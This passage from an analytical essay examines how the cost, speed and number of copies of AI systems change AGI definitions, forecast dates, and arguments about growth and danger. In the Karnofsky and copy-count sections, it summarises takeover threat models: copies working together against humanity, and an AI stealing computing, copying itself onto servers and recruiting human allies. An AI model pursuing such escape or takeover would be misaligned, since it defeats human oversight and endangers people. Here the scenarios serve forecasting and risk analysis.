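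Ord used a METR chart that shows how the manageable task length grows with the budget. Dividing the budget by the task length gives an hourly cost, which he compared with $120 for a human software engineer. At their most economical settings, the models ranged from 40 cents an hour for Grok 4 to $40 for o3. The hourly cost rose on longer tasks. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on tasks of about 45 minutes and $120 an hour on two-hour tasks, while o3 cost $350 an hour at its limit of 1.5 hours. Because an agent at its limit fails half the time, o3's cost per successful hour would be about $700 if failures cost as much as successes.

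Ord found moderate evidence that hourly costs were rising, and concluded that practical uses would fall further and further behind METR's trend. But he doubted some of his figures, because METR had estimated the prices of OpenAI's newer models from the price of an older, more expensive one.

Ord's method has a more basic problem. The budget in METR's chart is the most that an agent may spend on any one task, and most successful runs cost far less. Succeeding at some much longer tasks also raises an agent's measured limit, so the calculation can divide the budget for a four-hour task by 1.6 hours. Multiplying the token counts in METR's data by list prices gives a median cost of $1.29 for GPT-5's successes on tasks of one to two hours. Across successive leading models, successes near the measured limit cost about 3% of what a person would, with no upward trend. These figures may be too low,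 since agents probably succeed most often on the cheaper tasks, but they suggest that Ord's are much too high.

If 3% is about right, there is no delay for this kind of software task, and a price limit leaves the forecast unchanged. If Ord is right about the trend, the delay grows over time. Suppose prices fall tenfold a year, but each year's new abilities start at three times the previous year's multiple of human cost:

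| New ability first appears | Starting cost, compared with a person | Matches human cost |
|---|---|---|
| Start of 2027 | 100 times | Start of 2029 |
| Start of 2028 | 300 times | Mid-2030 |
| Start of 2029 | 900 times | End of 2031 |

New abilities appear 12 months apart but become affordable almost 18 months apart. Epoch would then be right that each ability soon becomes cheap, and Ord would also be right that practical use falls further behind.

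### What the price adds to a forecast date

The Metaculus forecast for a general AI system, 15 April 2030, sets no limit on the system's price. If the first system to meet the criteria costs 100 times as much as a person, a tenfold yearly fall in price would bring it level with a person in April 2032, and a threefold yearly fall would do so in mid-2034. For readers interested in jobs, the relevant date is therefore two to four years after the forecast, unless the system is cheap from the start.

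Cost explains much less of any gap between the dates for Metaculus's harder and easier questions, because neither question limits the price. The gap has to come mainly from the tasks. The model car task in the harder question is the only one that needs a robot, so slow progress in robotics alone could delay that question's date even if a system had passed everything else.

A definition with a stricter cost requirement can still have an earlier forecast date. In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, almost two years earlier than the Metaculus date. An Automated Coder has to be worth more to an AI company than all its human software engineers, so it can't be prohibitively expensive. That requirement alone would make the date later, so the difference must come from other things, such as the narrower range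 of work, the lack of any physical task, and Kokotajlo's own expectations about progress.

That forecast relies heavily on METR's trend in the length of tasks AI can manage. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the trend's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. He also cut the task length that an Automated Coder must manage, with 80% reliability, from three years of human work to one. If Ord is right about costs, a trend measured with generous budgets will give too early a date for a milestone that depends on affordability.

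Cost is also too small a factor to explain the longest forecasts. The 2023 survey of AI researchers gave a date of 2047 for HLMI, which must be cheaper than people. That is 17 years after the Metaculus date. If costs fell threefold each year, cost alone could explain the gap only if the first system cost about 130 million times as much as a person. The gap is much more plausibly due to the two groups answering in different years and about different tasks.

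### Price and speed in the Chicago Fed survey

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago working paper by Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), includes cost in its scenarios. Economists, AI company employees, policy researchers, successful forecasters and members of the public considered slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. An ability counts only if a system can use it "as inexpensively and as reliably as humans today".

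The full instructions set a price condition that the computing must cost no more than the salary of a suitable 2025 professional who spends the same amount of time attempting the task. Read literally, this gives a slower machine a higher limit. At $60 an hour, Deployment A's limit for 100 hours is $6,000, so it fails. The limits for Deployments B and C are $600 and $12, and both pass. But if C did the same $6 task in one minute, its limit would be $1 and it would fail. If A took 1,000 hours, its limit would be $60,000 and it would pass. Respondents probably assumed the simpler rule that the machine should cost no more than a person for the same task.

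The survey sets no general speed requirement, but some of its examples do. In the moderate scenario, robots wash dishes as quickly as people, and in the rapid scenario, AI researchers finish years of research in months or even days. The survey doesn't specify a number of copies, since an ability counts as soon as one system has it.

The average economist gave a 61.4% chance to moderate or rapid AI progress, but the median respondent in every group expected yearly economic growth of only 2.5%, and economists expected 3.5% in the rapid scenario. Karger and colleagues found that experts disagreed about the long-run economy mainly because they expected different effects from very capable AI, rather than different rates of AI progress. Some of this disagreement may come from different assumptions about the number of copies. An economist who imagines 100,000 copies of a system will reasonably expect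 less growth than one who imagines 10 million, and the scenario is consistent with both.

### What three results from 2026 report

Companies report their achievements in whatever units suit them, so each result is evidence for some definitions and not others.

In August 2026, Anthropic had a team of Claude agents write a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. It took them eleven days. People occasionally commented on priorities or offered encouragement, but the only mathematics they wrote was the one-line statement of the theorem. According to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*, the team had dozens of agents, and a mathematician had a five-year grant to do the same job.

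These details are relevant to definitions based on ability, speed or autonomy. They don't include a price, but Anthropic reports that the agents produced about six billion output tokens, using an internal model roughly comparable to Claude Fable 5.1. At Fable 5.2's list price of $40 per million output tokens, that would cost about $240,000, plus input tokens. If a mathematician costs $150,000 a year, five years of work would cost $750,000, so the agents were probably cheaper as well as faster.

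The token count also gives a rough speed. Six billion tokens in eleven days is about 6,300 a second, so each of 50 agents would have produced about 126 a second, some 15 times Epoch's assumed rate of human thought. That is within Amodei's range of 10 to 100 times human speed, but he also requires millions of copies. The result shows that dozens of copies can cooperate on a project that divides into thousands of separate lemmas, each of which a computer can check. It is weaker evidence about work whose parts are harder to check.

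*The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, November 2026) reports that GitHub's rewrite of the software behind its Copilot coding agent took about three and a half months, with an AI bill of about $120,000. One engineer, backed by a team, drove most of the work and estimated that it would once have taken a whole team a year or two. A five-person team, at $200,000 per person per year, would have cost $1 million to $2 million over that time.

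This is good evidence that AI can make software work cheaper, which matters for Cotra's definition because it allows for machines that only make workers more productive. It doesn't show that a machine meets the HLMI definition, which requires "unaided" work. The $120,000 doesn't include the wages of the engineer and the team, and the number of agents running at once isn't part of the result.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the median researcher at the company used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, which comes to $600,000 over 250 working days. Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* shows how quickly this spending had been growing. A company that spends this much on each researcher presumably finds the AI very useful, which is relevant to the Automated Coder definition. But OpenAI runs its own models, so its real cost may be well below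 list price.

A daily bill also combines cost, speed and number of copies. At $60 per hour of human work, $2,400 would pay for five copies working for eight hours at human speed, or one copy working for eight hours at five times human speed. If the bill doubles, the researcher may be using more copies, faster ones or a more expensive model. Without the number of finished tasks, nobody can calculate the cost per task or use the bill to judge whether the agents meet a human-cost definition.

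A price per success can mislead too. OpenAI said in the summer of 2026 that it had spent less than $2,000 on each of ten new mathematical proofs. Willison (2026) noted that the company hadn't said how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without finding a solution. If it had tried 100 problems at $2,000 each and solved ten, each proof would have cost $20,000 with the failures included.

### Brockman and the AGI Society

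When Brockman argued that AGI had arrived, cost was the only one of the three quantities he cited. Astra was 57% cheaper than OpenAI's previous model. That saving could cut the cost of a task from $60,000 to $25,800 or from $600 to $258, and only at $258 would Astra be cheaper than the professional. He set no threshold for speed or number of copies, although a product on general sale must run in many copies at once.

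The AGI Society fairly objected that the claim had no definition, test or threshold, but a claimant could supply all three without mentioning cost, speed or copies. For example, Brockman could define AGI as the ability to learn unfamiliar games, choose ARC-AGI-3 as the test and set the threshold at 95%. Astra would pass with the Provider Adapter. The claim would then be precise, but it would still leave open whether a bill of about $19,000 was acceptable, how long the system could take, and how many copies had to be able to run.

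Brockman and his critics could therefore agree on every test result and still disagree about whether AGI had arrived. If AGI means a system that can do the work at any price, the evidence from 2026 is strong for a growing range of digital tasks. The Fermat proof and the Copilot rewrite suggest that some large projects are already cheaper with AI than without it. But neither result shows that an employer could buy unaided work of most kinds at a human price, in a human working day and in whatever quantity it needed. Someone whose definition of AGI requires all of this can accept OpenAI's and Anthropic's results and still reasonably say that AGI hasn't arrived.

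## What the choice does to arguments about growth and danger

Many people expect the first human-level AI to transform the economy quickly, or to endanger humanity, because its developer could copy it. The argument from copies has four premises:

1. A human-level system exists.
2. The computers that trained it can run it.
3. They can run very many copies.
4. Many copies do a proportionate amount of work.

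If the first human-level system is also cheap, fast and able to run as many copies, it will provide a vast workforce. A definition of AGI that doesn't specify cost, speed or number of copies establishes only that the system is human-level.

### Several hundred million copies

In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (Cold Takes, 2022), Karnofsky imagines that in about 2036 a company builds a system that can do anything a person working remotely can do. With the computing power used to train it, the company could run several hundred million copies for about a year each. That is over a thousand times Google's workforce, and 5% to 10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money to rent more chips, and find ways to run more copies on each chip. Karnofsky concludes that AIs no smarter than people could defeat humanity if they worked together against it.

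The number comes from a simple formula:

copy-years = training compute ÷ (compute per second per copy × seconds in a year)

A copy-year is one copy working at human speed for a year without stopping. That is 8,760 hours, or about 4.4 years of human work at 2,000 hours a year. Karnofsky adapted his inputs from Cotra's report. The table compares them with a training run of 10²⁷ operations and with Cotra's estimate of 10¹⁵ operations a second for the human brain. The training run is about twice the size of the largest that Epoch AI lists.

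| | Training compute | Compute per second per copy | Copy-years | Years of human work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky | 10³⁰ | 10¹⁴ | about 300 million | about 1.4 billion |
| Smaller training run | 10²⁷ | 10¹⁵ | about 32,000 | about 140,000 |
| Same, with 100 times more computing per copy | 10²⁷ | 10¹⁷ | about 320 | about 1,400 |

The second row is equivalent to the staff of a large company, and the third to the staff of a medium-sized one. The system would count as AGI in all three rows under a definition based only on quality of work.

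The formula gives an amount of work, so the number of copies running at once also depends on how long the training took. If training took three months, the same chips could do 32,000 copy-years of work in that time by running 128,000 copies. In practice they would run fewer, because chips that generate text spend much of their time reading memory. For its estimate of OpenAI's digital workers, Epoch AI assumed the chips used only 5% to 30% of their arithmetic capacity.

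Comparing chips with brains is also a doubtful way to count workers. Epoch's median estimate for OpenAI in 2025, based on tokens, was 7 million workers. Dividing the same computing power by the brain's 10¹⁵ operations a second gives only about 100,000.

In a 2023 talk at Anthropic, Davidson counted forward passes instead. A forward pass is one run through the model, which in a language model normally produces one token. In his toy example, the training chips could do 40 million passes a second. If each pass did as much as a second of human work, the chips would match 40 million people. But he warned that the first AGI might need a thousand passes to match one second of a researcher's work, which would reduce the total to 40,000.

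He gave two replies to his own caveat. The first was that even 40,000 is far more than the hundreds of people who were then improving the leading models. The second was that some systems will eventually need only a few passes to match a second of expert thought. He accepted that the argument might not yet apply when AI can first automate AI research, and might apply only later. His second reply therefore defends the argument for a system that needs less computation than the first one to meet a definition based on ability.

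### The first two premises

The first premise is still in doubt for ordinary office work. In November 2026, Epoch AI tested six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on real tasks from its own work. According to its *Our latest work*, none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

The second premise is fairly safe, since computers that can train a model can also hold at least one copy of it. A developer can also rent more chips. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used only 20% to 30% of the world's AI computing in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*. Epoch also estimates that the memory on AI chips shipped through 2027 could support 33 million to 171 million agents running leading models at once, or billions running efficient open models. If it took 100 agents running leading models to match one person, all of those agents together would do the work of only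 330,000 to 1.7 million people at any moment.

### Ord on costly copies

How many copies a developer can run depends on how it made the system capable. Toby Ord's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (Forethought, 2025) compares spending more on training with letting the model do more computing on each task, called inference. If a model needs 100 times as much inference, the same chips can run only 1% as many copies.

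Ord suggests, as a rule of thumb, that ten times more inference compute improves a model about as much as five times more training compute. Suppose a developer starts with the 32,000 copy-years in the table and needs the improvement that 100 times the training compute would bring.

- By training: the developer makes the model ten times larger and trains it on ten times more data. Each copy costs ten times as much to run, but the developer now has 100 times the computing, so it gets 320,000 copy-years.
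- By inference: the developer keeps the same model and gives each task about 720 times more computing. It gets 44 copy-years.

The two systems are equally capable, but one provides a workforce about 7,000 times larger. These figures depend on extrapolating the rule a long way. Ord warns against relying too heavily on such formulas, because extra inference helps some tasks much more than others and many methods stop improving beyond a certain point.

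If developers rely on inference, the first human-level systems might cost more than the people they could replace. Ord sees this as an advantage because safety researchers could study the systems, and developers could show them to world leaders, before the systems changed society. Stealing such a model would also be less useful, because the thief would still have to pay to run it. GovAI's *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* also predicts fewer copies and a higher initial cost.

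*Implications of the inference scaling paradigm for AI safety* applies the point to Karnofsky's scenario by supposing that the first AGIs cost as much to run as OpenAI's o3 at its higher setting. In the ARC Prize test, that setting cost $4,560 for 13.8 minutes, a rate at which one copy would cost about $174 million a year.

Developers can also use heavy inference during training, so that copies of the finished model again need little compute to run. They let a model reason at length, then train a new model to give the same answers directly, and repeat the process. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero learned this way. When the finished program searched through possible moves, it had a rating of 5,185, far above the best human players. Without search it kept much of that skill but not all of it, with a rating of 3,055, about the level of a human professional.

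### Falling prices and a few fast copies

Ord's argument may hold for only a few years. Epoch AI estimates that the price of a given level of performance has fallen 13-fold a year since 2023. At that rate, a hundredfold disadvantage would last a little under two years. But some of the fall comes from cheaper chips and stronger competition, which don't increase the number of copies that existing chips can run. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that better methods alone account for a threefold fall each year, and at that rate the disadvantage would last about 4.2 years.

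A small number of copies could also matter if they worked on AI research. Epoch AI considered 7 million digital workers too few for explosive economic growth, even if each could fully replace a human worker, because the world has hundreds of times as many workers. But the leading AI companies have only about 10,000 employees between them. A developer that could afford only 320 copies might therefore assign them all to AI research.

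It might also run fewer copies faster. If the doubled price of Anthropic's fast mode reflects the hardware it uses, a copy running 2.5 times as fast uses five times as much computing power, so the same hardware can run only 64 copies instead of 320. Together they do half as much work, but they finish a chain of reasoning in 40 days instead of 100. *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* defends the value of speed by arguing that anyone who thinks a laboratory with fewer researchers and less time would make much less progress should expect more progress from one with many fast researchers.

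Definitions that require AI to be cheaper than people at everything have a problem, because expensive systems might begin to speed up AI research years before AI meets that requirement. The definition of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) is one example.

### Does twice the workforce do twice the work?

The fourth premise is weakest for research. A second factory doubles the number of cars produced, but a second research team produces nothing new if it discovers the same algorithm as the first. Trammell (2026) argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that a field can use only a limited number of researchers productively at any moment. Some steps have to wait for others, and each additional researcher needs a separate useful task.

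Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr, though he thinks developers could eventually make AI teams more varied than human ones. New copies can also start with everything their colleagues know, without years of education, and he expects a large one-time gain from this.

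A shortage of computing for experiments could hold back research too. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* discusses a formula from economics in which even unlimited AI researchers would speed up progress only about 30-fold. If research labour and computing have equal weight, the formula is

speed-up = (½ × L^(−0.2) + ½)^(−5)

where L is the amount of research labour compared with today and computing stays fixed. Ten times the labour gives 2.8 times the progress, a thousand times gives about 10, and the limit is 32.

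Suppose an AI company has 500 researchers. Adding 32,000 copies for a year would speed up its progress about eightfold, while adding 320 would not quite double it. These estimates are on the high side because they ignore the chips the copies would take away from experiments. Still, an eightfold increase would be dramatic. Davidson considered a tenfold increase in software progress frightening, because a year of it could improve training efficiency 10,000-fold.

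Progress could also accelerate if the copies found ways to run more copies on the same chips. In Davidson's example, one AI writes three research papers in three months, which doubles the number of copies. If the next doubling takes four papers, two copies finish them in two months, and progress speeds up. If it takes eight papers, they need four months, and progress slows down. So progress accelerates if each doubling takes less than twice the effort of the one before. In data on image-recognition software, the effort slightly less than doubled each time, but Davidson called these data very noisy. Trammell adds that acceleration also requires methods for dividing and combining research to improve quickly enough to keep the new copies useful.

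### What each definition contributes

The four premises show how much of the argument a definition already contains.

| Definition | Human-level system | Training computers can run it | Very many copies | Proportionate work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competent AGI | Yes | Silent | Silent | Silent |
| HLMI | Yes | Silent | Silent, though copies must be cheap | Silent |
| Amodei's "powerful AI" | Yes | Yes | Yes: millions | Partly: copies can cooperate as people do |

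Amodei can move from his definition to a large workforce with few further assumptions. But a system has to do much more to meet his definition than to count as Competent AGI, so his "powerful AI" may arrive later. Readers go wrong if they take the date from an easy definition and the consequences from a demanding one. For example, someone might read the Metaculus forecast of April 2030 and expect Karnofsky's hundreds of millions of copies that month.

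The running cost also determines whether copies can earn enough to pay for more copies, as Karnofsky expects. At $600 a task, only Deployment C makes a profit. Each of its copies costs about $263,000 a year to run and earns $26 million, which would pay for 99 more copies until the extra work lowered the price per task.

Price is less of an obstacle to an AI that steals its computing. Karnofsky worries that even if humans ran very few AIs, one could break into servers, copy itself and recruit human allies. An AI that needed 100 times as many chips would have more to steal and be harder to hide, but it wouldn't need to earn $60,000 for each task. Price also matters less when a single success is enough to create a danger. For example, a government might be willing to pay Deployment A's price for a system that could design a new weapon.

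### Restrepo's model of wages

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, separates the ability to do the work from the computing needed to do it at scale. Pascual Restrepo, an economist at Yale, defines AGI as the knowledge of how to turn computing into every kind of valuable work. The amount of each kind that gets done is

work done = human labour + computing assigned to the work ÷ α

where α is the computing needed to replace one unit of labour. While only people can do the work, α is infinite. AGI arrives when α is finite for every kind of work, however large it is, so the system behind Deployment A would qualify if it could do everything. Physical work counts too, with energy and machines included in the cost.

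Restrepo separately assumes that the economy's total computing grows without limit. He also assumes competitive markets, in which workers and owners of computing earn what they add to output. He then divides work into "bottleneck" and "supplementary" work. Growth can't continue indefinitely without more bottleneck work, such as producing energy, unless that work becomes enormously valuable. Growth can continue without more supplementary work, which might include live performance or hospitality.

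In the long run, computers do at least part of all the bottleneck work, because a fixed number of people couldn't keep up with the rest of a growing economy. People may still do some of it, and some supplementary work may remain entirely human. But an extra worker is now worth only the computing that they save:

long-run wage = rent of computing × computing needed to replace the worker

For example, if it takes ten chips to replace a worker and each rents for $2 an hour, the worker earns $20 an hour. An employer wouldn't pay more, because the chips could do the job instead. Supplementary jobs that people still do pay less than this, since otherwise it would be worth automating those jobs.

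The effect of expensive AI on wages depends on whether it is expensive for one job or for every job. If one job needed 1,000 chips instead of ten, the limit on its wage would rise to about $2,000 an hour, provided that the job used only a small part of the economy's computing. But if every job needed 100 times as many chips, each chip would produce a hundredth as much and rent for 2 cents an hour, so the worker would still earn $20 an hour.

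A higher cost for every job does delay the change. Labour's share of income can't exceed

human share = computing needed to replace all workers ÷ (that amount + total computing)

If there are 5 billion workers and replacing each one takes 10¹⁵ operations a second, this limit on labour's share falls to 10% when total computing reaches 4.5 × 10²⁵ operations a second. If replacing each worker takes 100 times as much computing, reaching 10% also takes 100 times as much, which would add 6.6 years if computing doubled every year. In either case labour's share eventually approaches zero, although wages don't.

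The cost doesn't change the long-run growth rate either. Output grows as fast as computing, or faster if AI also does science. In that case,

growth of output = growth of computing × (1 + 1 ÷ β)

where β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. If β is 2 and computing grows by 20% a year, output grows by 30%, enough to meet Cotra's growth threshold. It doesn't explode unless the supply of computing does.

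In the years before this, however, companies automate the least demanding work first if computing is scarce, and wages change gradually. When computing is plentiful, each new ability can displace workers as soon as developers discover it, and some wages fall suddenly. Expensive AI therefore gives workers more time to move to other jobs. Restrepo finds that total wages end up at least as high as before AGI if labour and computing are the only scarce resources, but some workers can lose a lot.

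The model deals with speed less well. It adds up computing, so two copies at half speed count the same as one at full speed, and slow AI matters only if it also uses more computing. But a slow system could delay a project whose steps have to happen in order, even if its computing were free.

### Is AGI a milestone?

In *AGI is not a milestone*, published in AI as Normal Technology, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that no level of AI capability will cause a sudden change, because companies need decades to develop products, train staff and reorganise work. They contrast AGI with the first nuclear weapon, which was obvious to everyone and changed world politics at once. In their view, a company's announcement that it had built AGI would give businesses and governments no reason to act.

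This objection is strongest against definitions based on ability. If a system first meets such a definition as Deployment A, employers have nothing to adopt. Even if copies were cheap, employers might have to wait for laws, procedures and customers to change before using them. Narayanan and Kapoor add that a medical researcher's job depends partly on permission to experiment on people, and that society shouldn't give AI this permission. They conclude that the phrase "outperform humans at most economically valuable work" in OpenAI's charter describes the state of the world and can't be tested in a laboratory.

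A definition with a price limit rules out high cost as a reason for slow adoption, but other reasons remain. HLMI would be cheaper than any worker, yet a hospital would still need to decide who was responsible for its mistakes. How long adoption would take is uncertain. In an August 2026 survey by Epoch AI and Ipsos, one in five US workers said that AI did work they used to give to a colleague or contractor. That is quick for a technology that reached most offices after 2022, but handing over a few tasks is much easier than reorganising a company.

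The objection that growth must wait for customers to adopt AI is weaker against definitions that also require many fast copies, because a developer with millions of copies could use them for its own research. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that AI research has other limits, including computing power, real-world data and researchers' habit of following fashionable ideas. They also accuse Amodei of confusing capability with power, since the people who deploy an AI decide whether it may order materials or direct experiments. That criticism is fair for permissions, but the number and speed of copies depend on the chips, and both affect how much harm the AI could do before anyone noticed that its permissions were too broad.

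Narayanan and Kapoor limit their claim in a similar way. They accept that they could be wrong about self-improving AI, and that it might cause some sudden effects. In Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, they and the AI 2027 forecasters agree that AI will be a normal technology before "strong AGI", which leaves open what happens afterwards. AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026) applies the normal-technology framework "unless and until" a break such as self-improvement occurs.

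Narayanan and Kapoor want early warning of such a break, and point out that definitions of AGI don't provide it. AI 2027's older definition of a superhuman coder comes closer to doing so, because it specifies how many agents a company can run and how quickly they finish research code. A company could meet that definition long before any hospital changed how it works.
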